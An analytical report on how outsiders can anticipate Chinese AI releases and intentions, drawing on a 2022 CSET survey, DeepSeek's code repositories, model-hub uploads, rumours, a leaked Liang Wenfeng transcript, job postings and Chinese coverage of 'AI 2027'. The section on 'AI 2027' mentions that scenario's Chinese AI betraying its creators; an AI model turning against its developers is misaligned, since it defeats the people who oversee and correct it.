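In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, CSET published *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of who in China was working towards "general" AI, meaning software that can cope with new situations by itself. To find them, the researchers searched Chinese websites and news, then added speakers from conferences on the subject, scientists at brain research institutes and, through CNKI, people who had published in Chinese academic journals. They argued that nobody can track Chinese technology without Chinese-language sources, and that most of the good material is in Chinese.

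The result was a set of 30 profiles, ten each for ordinary computational AI, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation appears twice, so there are 29 organisations. Today's seven best-known developers fared as follows:

| Developer | Existed in July 2022? | Had a profile? | Was there a profile of a group it grew from? |
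|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | – |
| Tencent | Yes | Yes | – |
| ByteDance | Yes | No | – |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | Partly: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where its co-founder Tang Jie had a leading role |
| MiniMax | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No: High-Flyer is missing |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | Indirectly: its founder had studied under Tang |

The survey found two of the five that existed and gave a useful lead to a third. Among its ten profiles in computational AI, Baidu and Huawei were also sensible choices. But another profile covered Bohai University, a provincial institution included because one of its academics organised conferences on general AI.

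The omissions are partly a result of the selection criteria Hannas and colleagues used, which were professional standing, published research and declarations of intent. In July 2022 High-Flyer had only its chips to show, which were not a criterion. ByteDance's omission is harder to excuse, as it was already one of China's largest technology companies. But the survey covered several possible routes to general AI and was not a forecast of who would build the best language models. Hannas and colleagues also warned that they might have missed something "hiding in plain sight", as they did with High-Flyer.

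The profiled companies' stated ambitions were also a poor guide to what they would do next. In late 2021, Alibaba announced a model with 10 trillion parameters, about 15 times V3's total, and Hannas and colleagues quoted its plan to bring the model close to human level. But a different model family, Qwen, later made Alibaba a leading developer.

Hannas and colleagues intended the list as the start of a "watchboard", a monitoring system for Chinese AI. It would include a database of people, organisations and the links between them, and a program that would scan online news for important names and technologies and alert researchers. They hoped this would prevent surprises as well as exaggerated fears, and gave the fear of a supposed Soviet lead in missiles around 1960 as an example.

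The watchboard would probably have flagged High-Flyer's April 2023 announcement, because "general artificial intelligence" was an obvious search term. But it would also have flagged the many other companies announcing large models that spring, and given the researchers no reason to look at High-Flyer first.

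## What do code repositories show before a release?

Research papers show what a laboratory has tried, but code for running a model is a stronger sign of what it plans to release, because engineers rarely spend weeks making a design fast unless they expect people to use it. In January 2026, DeepSeek added code for an unknown model, "MODEL1", to one of its public libraries. Readers of that code correctly described parts of V4, the company's next flagship, three months before its release. They could not tell from the code how capable V4 would be, and they expected the wrong release date.

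### Why unreleased models leave traces

To generate text from a model's weights, a user needs a program that carries out the model's calculations. Most developers use a shared program, such as vLLM, SGLang or Hugging Face's Transformers library. These programs can run any model whose design they already support, but a new design needs new code. Somebody has to write that code before the release if people are to use the model on the first day.

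Supporting V4 took a lot of work. *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), by LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, describes a new system for managing the model's memory and new routines for several generations of chips. The developers also had to rebuild most of the operations for the companion training software. LMSYS thanked DeepSeek for its collaboration, so the developers probably saw the design before the release.

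V4 ran badly on software that was not ready for it. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's own program for running models did not work well with V4, and had to repair part of the program's code. AMD's software also performed poorly in the first days, but was more than 100 times faster by day 26. A laboratory that wants outsiders to adopt its model therefore has a reason to prepare public code early, even though this reveals some of its plans.

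### What different files give away

A model's configuration file, which lists its dimensions, can reveal its size almost exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, gives the dimensions of the larger version, V4-Pro. It has 61 layers, each with 385 experts, and each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers:

3 × 7,168 × 3,072 × 385 × 61 ≈ 1.55 trillion parameters

The true total is 1.6 trillion, so anyone who saw these few numbers before the release could have estimated it to within a few percent.

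Code for the attention step reveals much less about a model's size. The smaller version, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth of V4-Pro's total, but both store the same kind of entry for earlier text, 512 numbers long, so the same code can serve both. The code can't show capability either. Before the final stages of training, V4-Pro correctly answered 55.2% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge, and V4-Flash 30.1%.

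R1 is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on code. It had the same architecture as V3, so a program that could run V3 needed no new code for R1's calculations, and an analyst watching only this kind of code would have had no warning of its release.

### The discovery of MODEL1

FlashMLA is DeepSeek's library of attention kernels, small programs that run directly on a chip. Around 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of R1, DeepSeek updated the library, and readers found the name MODEL1 next to V32, the label for V3.2. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4*, counted 28 mentions of MODEL1 across 114 files.

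It is unclear who noticed first. Gülen credits users of LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Two Chinese accounts, PaperAgent (*Inside DeepSeek’s FlashMLA Update*) and Data Party THU (*What DeepSeek’s Secret “Model1” Reveals About the Upcoming V4 LLM*), also analysed the change, but the surviving copies of their articles have no dates. Gülen's article and TechNode's both appeared on 21 January, so the change took about a day to reach the English-language press, compared with 383 days for Liang Wenfeng's first interview. Reading Chinese gave little or no advantage here, because the code and its comments are in English.

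The table compares what people inferred before the release with V4 as released on 24 April. Lead times run from 21 January unless the table gives another date.

| Inference | Basis | V4 in April | Result | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL1 is a new design, separate from V3.2 | Code | New attention and new links between layers | Hit | 93 days |
| Attention uses 512 numbers per entry, down from 576 | Code | 512 | Hit | 93 days |
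| A more compact memory layout | Code | Yes, but most of the saving came from elsewhere | Partial hit | 93 days |
| The model targets Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips | Code | Yes, and Huawei's Ascend chips too | Partial hit | 93 days |
| V4 will use mHC | A paper | Yes | Hit | 114 days from the paper |
| V4 will use Engram | A paper | No | Miss | – |
| Release in mid-February | Press reports | 24 April | Miss by nearly ten weeks | – |
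| V4 will handle images and video | A press report | Text only | Miss | – |

All four inferences that people drew directly from the code were at least partly right, but they amount to one success because they all describe one update to one library. Both press forecasts failed.

An analyst using the 30-day rule from section 1 would also have counted MODEL1 as a false alarm, because no flagship followed within 30 days. Even a 90-day rule would have missed V4 by three days. The code showed that DeepSeek was preparing to run a new design, but training and testing can take months more, and nothing in the library showed how far they had got. The forecast of a mid-February release came from earlier press reports, and the discovery probably made people more confident in it than they should have been.

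### The memory layout

Engineers call the numbers that attention stores for earlier text the KV cache. According to PaperAgent, V3.2 used 656 bytes for each entry and MODEL1 used 576. The V4 report confirms this closely. Of the 512 numbers in an entry, 64 record position and take two bytes each, while the other 448 take one byte each:

64 × 2 + 448 × 1 = 576 bytes

This ignores a few bytes of scaling factors that the format may also need. Going from 656 to 576 saves 12%, but DeepSeek says V4-Pro's cache for a million tokens is 90% smaller than V3.2's.

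Nearly all of the difference comes from storing fewer entries. V3.2 kept one entry for every token in every layer. In V4, about half the layers keep one entry for every four tokens, and the rest keep one for every 128. That averages to (1/4 + 1/128) ÷ 2, or about 13% as many entries as V3.2. Each entry is also smaller, which brings the total to about 11%, close to the 10% DeepSeek reports.

The January accounts missed this change, although PaperAgent noticed that the code had parameters for an "extra" cache and described it as a second stage. LMSYS later explained that the ordinary cache holds the last 128 tokens in full, while the extra one holds the compressed entries for older text. This explanation also makes it nearly certain that MODEL1 was V4. An expert in attention might have guessed what the extra cache was for in January, but the parameter names alone did not reveal its purpose.

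### mHC and Engram

The forecast that V4 would use mHC (manifold-constrained hyper-connections) came from a DeepSeek paper of 31 December 2025. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to its input and passes the sum on. Hyper-connections, which ByteDance researchers proposed in 2024, replace this single path with several parallel streams and mix them at every layer:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

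Here *X*ₗ is the set of streams entering layer *l*, *F*ₗ is the layer's own calculation, and *A*ₗ, *B*ₗ and *C*ₗ control the mixing. The risk comes from *B*ₗ, because its effect compounds from layer to layer. If each mixing step amplified the signal by 10%, the signal would grow about 335-fold over V4-Pro's 61 layers, and training would become unstable.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) solves this by restricting *B*ₗ to tables of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. With two streams, for example, each might become 90% of itself plus 10% of the other. Such a step can only average the streams, so it can't amplify them. V4 uses four streams, and with DeepSeek's optimisations the technique makes a training stage take 6.7% longer.

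Engram, from January 2026, gives a model a memory in the form of a large table of fixed word patterns. Each time "New York City" appears, an ordinary model has to work out from the separate words that they name one place. With Engram, the model can look up the pattern instead of repeating the calculation.

The Engram paper gave reason to think V4 was more likely to include mHC than Engram, though many readers expected both because both papers were new. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) compares models with and without Engram that otherwise share the same default design. That design already included mHC with four streams and Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training. V4 adopted both mHC and Muon. Engram was the feature being tested, in models trained on 262 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of V4's training text.

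A forecaster who distinguished the default settings from the experiment would have expected mHC and doubted Engram. This way of reading a laboratory's papers is useful but can fail. For example, the test models also used the compressed attention that DeepSeek introduced in V2, but V4 replaced that attention.

Engram arrived one model later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) includes it in the design of the model that DeepSeek released in September, 139 days after V4. That model can also interpret images. The forecasts about Engram and images were therefore right about the direction of DeepSeek's research but wrong about which model would have these features. That mistake would have been serious only for somebody who had to know what V4 could do.

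### How a guess became a finding

On 21 January TechNode wrote that some developers had speculated that the next model might include Engram, and Gülen mentioned "potential implementations". Data Party THU, an account run by a Tsinghua University data centre, attributed the idea to community discussions. Around the start of March, Recode China AI's *DeepSeek’s Next Move* (2026) reported in English that references to Engram appeared "throughout the codebase".

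The newsletter lists five clues: the 512-number dimension, Blackwell support, token-level sparse attention, a mechanism called "Value Vector Position Awareness", and Engram. Data Party THU had already listed the same five in the same order, with the same performance figure, so the newsletter probably drew on that analysis or a copy of it. Data Party THU produced its analysis by asking Google's Gemini model to interpret the code.

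At least two of the other clues were also misleading. DeepSeek had already published code for token-level sparse attention, in which the model uses only the most relevant earlier tokens, alongside V3.2 in September 2025, according to FlashMLA's news list. The position mechanism was supposedly a cure for models losing track of position in long texts, but the V4 report describes what is probably the same mechanism as a more routine correction. V4 uses one set of numbers for two purposes, which lets position information into the results as a side effect, and an extra step corrects for it.

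The AI model's summary of the code change got the 512 right. Checking its other points against the library's history would have taken a few minutes, but apparently nobody who repeated them did so.

### Which chips?

The Blackwell clue had the same weakness. Nvidia's engineers had already added code for Blackwell, the company's newest chips at the time, to FlashMLA in August 2025. A chip company has its own reasons to make popular software run well on its products, so such code is poor evidence of what the laboratory plans to use.

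Before releasing V4, DeepSeek worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to adapt it, and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access. The press reported this before people reading the code did. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* repeats the report from Reuters, which got it from The Information. Recode China AI's March article also included it.

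A second DeepSeek library, DeepGEMM, shows how public code can mislead about hardware. DeepSeek added a program called Mega MoE that handles a mixture of experts in one continuous operation. Machine Heart, in *DeepSeek Introduces Mega MoE and FP4 Indexer*, relayed a guess that the company was training on Nvidia chips, not on Chinese chips as rumoured. The V4 report later said that DeepSeek had tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, with speed gains of 50–73% for ordinary use, but DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version. The guess may still be right, because a test of Mega MoE on Huawei chips doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train the model.

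The DeepGEMM update was a good clue to V4's design. It contained code for hyper-connections and for storing numbers in four bits, and V4 uses both. The surviving account of the update is undated, so it is unclear how long before V4's release the update appeared.

### Traces of other laboratories' models

In late March 2025, an engineer on Alibaba's Qwen team submitted code for Qwen3 to Hugging Face's Transformers library, about five weeks before Alibaba released the models at the end of April. The code correctly indicated that Qwen3 would include both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models. Its documentation also named Qwen3-15B-A2B, a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active. Users who wanted a model for a home computer looked forward to it, but Alibaba never released it. The two mixture-of-experts models that Alibaba did release had 30 billion and 235 billion parameters.

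A large model can leave almost no trace in code repositories before its release if it reuses an existing design. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025, is an example. According to Moonshot's deployment guide, the company reused the design of DeepSeek's V3 to save others the work of supporting a new one. Programs that ran V3 needed only small changes to run K2, so anyone watching vLLM or SGLang for a new design would have missed it.

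Labs also borrow each other's designs, which makes it harder to tell whose model a code change is for. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's kind of sparse attention, and *FlashMLA 深度解析* (ggaaooppeenngg, 2026), a Chinese developer's guide from two weeks before V4's release, explains how to set up DeepSeek's FlashMLA library for GLM-5. An improvement to FlashMLA may therefore come from somebody who wants to run GLM-5. For V4's training, LMSYS in turn adapted kernels that other developers had written for GLM-5.

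### Uploads to model hubs

When a laboratory uploads a model's weights before announcing it, the public can see the model's size and design. In December 2024 the software developer Simon Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that the weights of V3 were on Hugging Face without a description or an announcement. He could already report the model's 685 billion parameters, its number of experts and its download size of 687.9 gigabytes. DeepSeek later gave a figure of 671 billion parameters, which leaves out a small component that predicts an extra token ahead.

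Published weights are the most reliable kind of trace, since anyone can test the model, but they also appear last. DeepSeek published its V3 report the day after the weights appeared. The gap was similar for V4.1-Flash. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists the launch weights under 9 September, and DeepSeek (2026) dated its announcement 10 September.

A laboratory's own chatbot can give earlier warning of a release. By late February 2026, DeepSeek was testing a model that could take in a million tokens at once, according to *DeepSeek Launches Model Update with 1M Context Window*, a summary of a Reddit post. V4 had the same capacity when it came out about two months later. The source is weak, but thousands of users could have checked the claim by pasting in a long document.

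### What a laboratory can hide

The lead time depends mostly on when a company publishes its code. DeepSeek released the FlashMLA kernels for V3.2 on the day it launched the model, so outsiders had no warning. It published some of the kernels for V4 three months before launch. When it launched V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek said it would work with outside developers on support for the model, so some of the shared code may have come after the release.

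Engineers can also keep work in private repositories or disguise it. "MODEL1" was itself a neutral label, and PaperAgent noticed that DeepSeek had removed one comment marking the extra cache as specific to MODEL1 but left the cache's parameters in place. A search for the name would no longer find that line, though someone who understood the function still could.

A company that runs a model only on its own computers, as ByteDance does with the models behind Doubao, can adapt its software without adding support for the model to public repositories. Repositories are therefore more useful for forecasting releases from laboratories that publish weights than from those that don't, and a lack of activity in them is no evidence that a company has no release coming.

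Counting code changes without reading them can make unrelated changes look like signs of a new model. Nvidia's contribution to FlashMLA on 1 August 2025 had nothing to do with a new DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek released V3.1 later that month, so the 30-day rule would have counted it as a correct prediction. In late November 2026, 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had added code for Huawei's Ascend 950 chip that reaches up to 98.5% of the hardware's maximum speed. An automatic alert would treat this as another MODEL1. But the new kernel combines the same steps, in the same order, as the attention described in the V4 report, so its purpose is more likely to speed up existing models on Chinese chips than to prepare for a new one.

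## What can be learned from forums, WeChat accounts and interviews?

Analysts learn what a laboratory's leaders intend, and how far behind they think they are, mostly from what people write and say, usually in Chinese. Engineers leave traces of a coming model in public code, but the code reveals little about the leaders' views. Some of the people writing and speaking build the models, though many more only comment on them.

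### Who posts where

- Zhihu carries long answers to questions such as what to make of a new model. Laboratory engineers sometimes answer under their own names, next to students, investors and hobbyists.
- Xiaohongshu carries short posts, including recruiting notes, complaints about work and photographs of conference slides. Most accounts use nicknames.
- Technology outlets such as QbitAI (量子位) and Synced (机器之心, "Machine Heart") publish on WeChat, often within hours of a new paper or model. They depend on the companies for access, and other sites republish their articles.
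- LatePost (晚点) and Waves, which ran Liang Wenfeng's two interviews, question founders at length. The founder decides whether to talk, but the reporter can press for details.
- X carries posts in English by Chinese researchers who want engineers abroad to notice their models. China blocks the site, so these posts are mainly for foreigners.

An analyst can often confirm in a few minutes that a writer who claims to have trained a model worked on it, because technical reports list their authors. Engineers also tend to know one part of the work in detail. An anonymous post that gives a model's size, price, chips and release date is therefore suspicious, because few people in a company know all four.

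### The model that never came

On 25 April 2025, a Chinese account whose owner claimed to be a veteran cryptocurrency investor published a post about R2, supposedly DeepSeek's next reasoning model. According to the post, R2 would have 1.2 trillion parameters, 78 billion of them active, its unit cost would fall by 97.3%, and its release was imminent. The same figures then appeared in English on the hardware site TechPowerUp, on the technology site BGR and in Ammon News' *China’s DeepSeek ups AI stakes as R2 rumours fly fast*.

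| Version | Whom it credited | What was 97.3% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese post | Nobody | "Unit cost" |
| TechPowerUp | An "AI insider" on X, then DeepSeek itself | Training cost per unit |
| BGR | "Rumors" | The cost of training and of running the model, against GPT-4 |
| Ammon News | "Reports in the Chinese media" | The price to users, against GPT-4o |

OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o at the time, and the rumoured price for R2 was $0.27, or 97.3% less. The 97.3% figure therefore probably began as a price comparison, and only Ammon News kept that meaning. But Ammon also gave the input price as $0.70, which is ten times BGR's figure and, implausibly, higher than the output price. None of the three English versions named the account that published the post, so their readers could not judge its owner.

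R2 did not appear that week. On 13 August, Gizmochina (2025) reported a new launch window that had come from DeepSeek's own chatbot, which has no access to the company's schedule. A day later, TrendForce (2025) relayed a press report that DeepSeek had yet to complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which had supposedly been used to train R2. DeepSeek's next flagship was V4, which had 1.6 trillion parameters and came out 364 days after the post.

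Established outlets made the same kind of mistake. In March 2025, Sina Technology reported, citing one source, that DeepSeek would release R2 on 17 March. DeepSeek called the report "false news" the day it appeared (Li, 2025, *DeepSeek Dismisses R2 Rollout Next Week*) and did not release R2 on 17 March.

A rumour about a hidden relationship can last indefinitely because, unlike a rumour about a release date, it can't be checked on a particular day. The Jamestown Foundation found no evidence for the forum claim that DeepSeek has ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but no future event is likely to disprove it.

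### Do Chinese sources still come first?

Liang's first interview took 383 days to reach English readers in any form, but his next long statement took about one day once it was public. He spoke to investors online for 3 hours and 44 minutes on 20 May 2026. Fragments circulated among Chinese AI and investor circles for about a month, according to the finance channel of the news site ifeng, and a 42-page transcript spread online on the night of 22 July. The next day, ifeng's technology channel published a digest (凤凰网科技, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）*, 2026), and the English service of the Shanghai business outlet Yicai covered the main points (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). A longer English article followed on 26 July (Feng, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, 2026).

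An ordinary reader of Chinese websites was therefore only hours ahead, while someone with friends among the investors could have been weeks ahead. The English press even had part of the story first. Two days after the meeting, Bloomberg Law quoted unnamed people as saying that DeepSeek would put research ahead of short-term revenue.

That report is one of the few independent checks on the transcript. 姚 (2026) collected others in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, a Chinese business column, and searched for the original recording but found none. Many readers accepted the document because it sounded like Liang. That is weak evidence, because his two interviews are public and a language model could imitate them. 李 and 温 (2026), reporters at the National Business Daily, provide better evidence in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. An institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed to them that the meeting took place and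 that the content was genuine, although DeepSeek did not answer their questions. DeepSeek also suspended its second funding round after the remarks went viral, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*.

The wording is less reliable than the document as a whole. According to a note in the transcript, software transcribed the recording and an AI model edited it without separating the speakers, and some names and numbers may be wrong. In one passage, Liang says staff cheered when he cut a model's price to a quarter. The ifeng digest calls the model "DCP" and explains this as "decode context parallelism", while ifeng's finance channel tells the same story about V4. "DCP" is probably a mishearing of "V4 Pro".

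Another error may have hidden the most useful remark in the talk. In a translation of selected questions and answers published by the research firm Momentum Works, an investor asks about a coding agent "catching up to the MILES/office level". Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain and the "MIS" one is not. A translator's note explains MILES as DeepSeek's own training software, which makes little sense as something for DeepSeek to catch up to. "Office" is more likely Opus, and "MILES" and "MIS" are more likely Mythos, both Anthropic models. If so, Liang was telling investors that he was fairly confident of matching Opus but not Mythos. The error was already in the Chinese transcript, so reading the Chinese would not have been enough to notice it.

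### How far behind do the leaders say they are?

Leaders of four Chinese laboratories spoke at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) covered it in English two days later. The technology blogger Cyber Zen Heart (赛博禅心) released a 40-page Chinese transcript, about half of which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

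| Speaker | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu | January 2026 | The gap "might still be widening" |
| Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen | January 2026 | A 20% chance of a Chinese leader, which is "already very optimistic" |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | January 2026 | The probability is "actually quite high" |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | May 2026 | Between six months and two years behind |

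Even the one clear number, 20%, is uncertain. In *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, Liu quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent", so 20% may have been Lin's upper limit.

Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* points out that Zhipu had only just listed in Hong Kong, which gave Tang, its founder, a reason to sound confident. He had little to gain by saying that Chinese developers release open models partly to make themselves feel good, so the remark is better evidence than praise would have been. But speakers at this event could also benefit from pessimism. Tang suggested that the government could help researchers find more time for innovation, and the moderator closed the panel by appealing for more capital and computing power.

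Lin called the question dangerous because speakers at such events are not supposed to "pour cold water over everything". He also said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, which helps explain the gap but is also an argument for buying more chips. Yao was appearing in public for the first time as a Tencent employee, and an optimistic answer suited a new recruit. But his optimism depended on China getting its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas.

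Liang's estimate of how far DeepSeek is behind is unclear. The ifeng digest has him say in a single passage that it is 12 months behind, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months, and then "simply put" two years behind, with a twentieth of the American computing power. He may have been correcting himself, the digest may have merged separate remarks, or the software may have mixed in an investor's words. An analyst who quoted any one of these figures as DeepSeek's own view would be choosing among conflicting estimates. Liang wanted to cut the gap to six or even three months.

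Liang was more specific about computing power. He estimated that the largest American model activates about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese models activate tens of billions. He said that DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 to train a model of the American size, not counting chips for research, and that even the whole 50 billion yuan funding round would not be enough. If the 160,000 Huawei chips in DeepSeek's reported data centre plan are 950s, they are 80% of the number Liang gave, so the transcript helps to show what the centre might be for.

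Liang also told investors that the gap came down to resources and that Chinese talent was as good as American talent. This claim served his interests, because investors could supply money for chips. However, he contributed 40% of the round himself, according to Momentum Works, so he apparently believed it.

Others support the point about chips. Lin put the American advantage in computing power at 10 to 100 times, which includes Liang's figure of 20. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that practitioners in Shanghai in July 2026 described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading ones, and said that training frontier models still relied largely on foreign chips accessed through partners abroad. The speakers agree much more about computing power than about months or probabilities.

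State media emphasised a smaller gap. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in performance, "the lowest on record". This doesn't contradict Liang, because a few points on a test scale can correspond to many months of work. The figure may be a rounding of the 2.7% that the Stanford researchers had reported from a leaderboard in the spring.

Company leaders can also sound confident while avoiding the question of who will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI "a certainty" in September 2025. His statement does not address that question, and his company sells the cloud computing that AGI would require.

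### Chinese coverage of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario American forecasters published on 3 April 2025, describes AI systems overtaking human researchers within about two years, Chinese spies stealing an American model, and a Chinese AI betraying its creators. One version includes a coup against the Communist Party. Researchers searched Chinese platforms for discussion of the scenario, focusing on 4 to 7 April. They analysed nine items: one article in mainstream outlets, a Zhihu thread, two videos, and five posts on blogs and similar sites.

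The mainstream article came out less than a day after the scenario, first on WeChat and then on Sina Finance and The Paper, a Shanghai news site. Its timeline left out everything about China. It also said the scenario was 76 pages long instead of 71, and other items repeated the mistake. Shared errors like this are a good sign of copying, so an analyst should not count these articles as independent confirmation.

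Writers on smaller sites were more open. A post on Juejin, a site for programmers, labelled the scenario science fiction and covered model theft and even Taiwan, but it had only 24 views. On a personal blog, Liu Wei called China "East Big" (东大) and discussed the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal. One blogger on Tencent News left out the rivalry but kept the line about China "awakening" in 2026, and joked that China had already awakened.

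The researchers think the cuts were probably self-censorship by authors who feared losing their accounts. The *AI 2027* website stayed accessible in China, and the researchers suggest that censors ignored it because few people were reading about it. That explanation fits poorly with their own figure of 155,480 views for the Zhihu thread, far more than for any other item with a known count. Users in the thread argued openly about chip controls and the race with the United States.

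They also treated a 46-minute video as evidence of editing. It showed the first four sections, in order, of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, and ended before the part on the race with China. But the uploader may just have stopped there.

The researchers propose watching such coverage over time because outsiders can't easily tell whether China's leaders think they are in a race to AGI. If the leaders came to regard AGI as a matter of national security, the researchers would expect more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, more uniform discussion at home, and official messages about China's own ambitions. If forecasts kept circulating freely, that might mean AGI was not yet a security priority.

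The idea is reasonable, but nine items from one week are only a starting point. Editors would remove any mention of a coup against the Party from an article on any subject, so we can learn little about AGI in particular from the cuts. A useful comparison would be an equally sensitive foreign report unrelated to AI. The researchers warn against reading too much into one article, and say they cannot tell whether an author, an editor or an official made the cuts.

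Policy documents show official aims more directly. Johnson traces explicit support for AGI in local plans, including Beijing's in 2023 and Shanghai's in April 2025, so the third change had partly happened before *AI 2027* came out. But Johnson sometimes stretches the evidence. For example, Johnson takes the industry ministry's reference to 通用大模型 ("general-purpose large models") in a June 2025 statement as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but this is an ordinary term for systems like DeepSeek's.

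The leaked talk is better evidence of what censors allow people to say about the gap. Chinese news sites published long extracts in which the country's best-known AI founder said China was up to two years behind and could not afford to train the largest models. Officials evidently either did not try to stop this or did not act in time. Momentum Works, by contrast, called parts of the transcript more sensitive and translated only some of the questions and answers.

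### Guided, promotional and planted text

Public opinion guidance (舆论导向) is an official Communist Party policy. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, defines it as shaping what people read, which goes further than deleting forbidden material. The policy gives the state press a standing reason to celebrate progress in AI, which the government has called a focus of international competition since 2017.

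Guidance also affects the AI tools an analyst might use. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, both Chinese models and foreign products built on them, and found none completely free of it, even in English. Removing a model's refusals did not remove the slant. The topics were mostly political, such as religion, human rights and China's reputation. Using Qwen to summarise a policy debate is therefore riskier than using it to translate a post about memory layouts.

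Company publicity is just as well documented and probably affects AI forecasts more. Zhipu co-hosted the conference at which its founder spoke, and every laboratory chooses which test results to publish. Some statements to foreigners are hard to interpret for other reasons. Laboratory leaders told the Asia Society's visitors that the government was not pressing them to close their models, while the press reported that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. The leaders may have been right, badly informed, or careful about what they told foreigners.

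In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to produce convincing false material for Western analysts, but cites no case in which this has happened. Haver also reports that in 2023, researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science warned that China's competitors might use AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts.

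The R2 post shows that detailed false text can reach Western readers without a government's help. Its author may have wanted attention or money. TechPowerUp's version named a supposed DeepSeek partner, Tuowei Information, whose shares trade in Shenzhen. A story like this can push up a partner's share price, though nobody has shown that this was the aim.

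## What do job advertisements reveal about a laboratory's plans?

Planted or promotional text is less of a problem in job advertisements than in forum posts and interviews, because a company that misdescribes a job gets the wrong applicants. The company also has to name the skills it lacks, and these often point to a product it has not announced. In early March 2026, for example, OpenAI was advertising 15 jobs for a consumer device, including one for a camera software engineer and one for a researcher to run AI models on the device. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, inferred that the device would be portable, with a camera and its own AI chip. They think advertisements are less useful for judging existing products, because a new engineer might be extending an old feature or building a new one.

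Counting advertisements can be misleading. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one listing may lead to one hire, ten or none, and a team with 20 open jobs may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Recruiters also reuse old wording and leave advertisements online after plans change. Companies staff some projects without advertising, by moving their own people or recruiting through personal contacts.

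Readers can also misinterpret an accurate advertisement. In June 2026 a DeepSeek recruitment poster asked for good communication skills in Chinese, and some people concluded that the company did not hire foreigners. Cui Tianyi, who heads the team that was recruiting, replied that American companies likewise expect their staff to work in English, according to 华侨网's *DeepSeek开启大规模招聘，团队负责人否认“不招外国人”* (2026).

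### Epoch AI's study of 1,604 postings

On 23 June 2026, Wu and colleagues at Epoch AI took a snapshot of the careers sites of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. DeepSeek had only 47 of the 1,604 postings, so we can learn little about it from the combined percentages.

The postings on chips vary in strength as evidence. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up the software that runs its flagship language model, using Nvidia's programming system and a library that works only with Nvidia chips, which is firm evidence that ByteDance runs models on Nvidia hardware. Another ByteDance posting gave priority to people who knew Huawei's or Cambricon's chips, which shows only an interest in alternatives. Z.ai said in a posting that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Chinese chips. But that model has 16 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues think it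 is 10 to 100 times smaller than the laboratory's largest. Their best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. The postings fit this guess but can't establish it, because companies do not advertise how many chips they have.

Startups were recruiting for data centres too. MiniMax wanted technical staff to help build its own, Moonshot was hiring people to buy cloud computing and procure data centres, and DeepSeek was looking for someone to work at a site in Inner Mongolia.

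Wu and colleagues found nothing about renting computing power abroad, which is a way around American export controls. This is weak evidence that Chinese companies don't do it, because a company needs few new staff to sign such a contract and has good reasons not to publicise it. The practitioners who met the Asia Society's visitors in Shanghai said that Chinese companies do rent computing power abroad.

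Company accounts offer a partial check on the postings. Z.ai was mostly hiring business salespeople, and in 2025 it earned 73.7% of its revenue from running models on its customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax was mostly hiring marketing staff and had 16 openings in San Francisco, which fits a company that sells mainly to consumers abroad. The postings are consistent with the accounts, but the accounts were already public.

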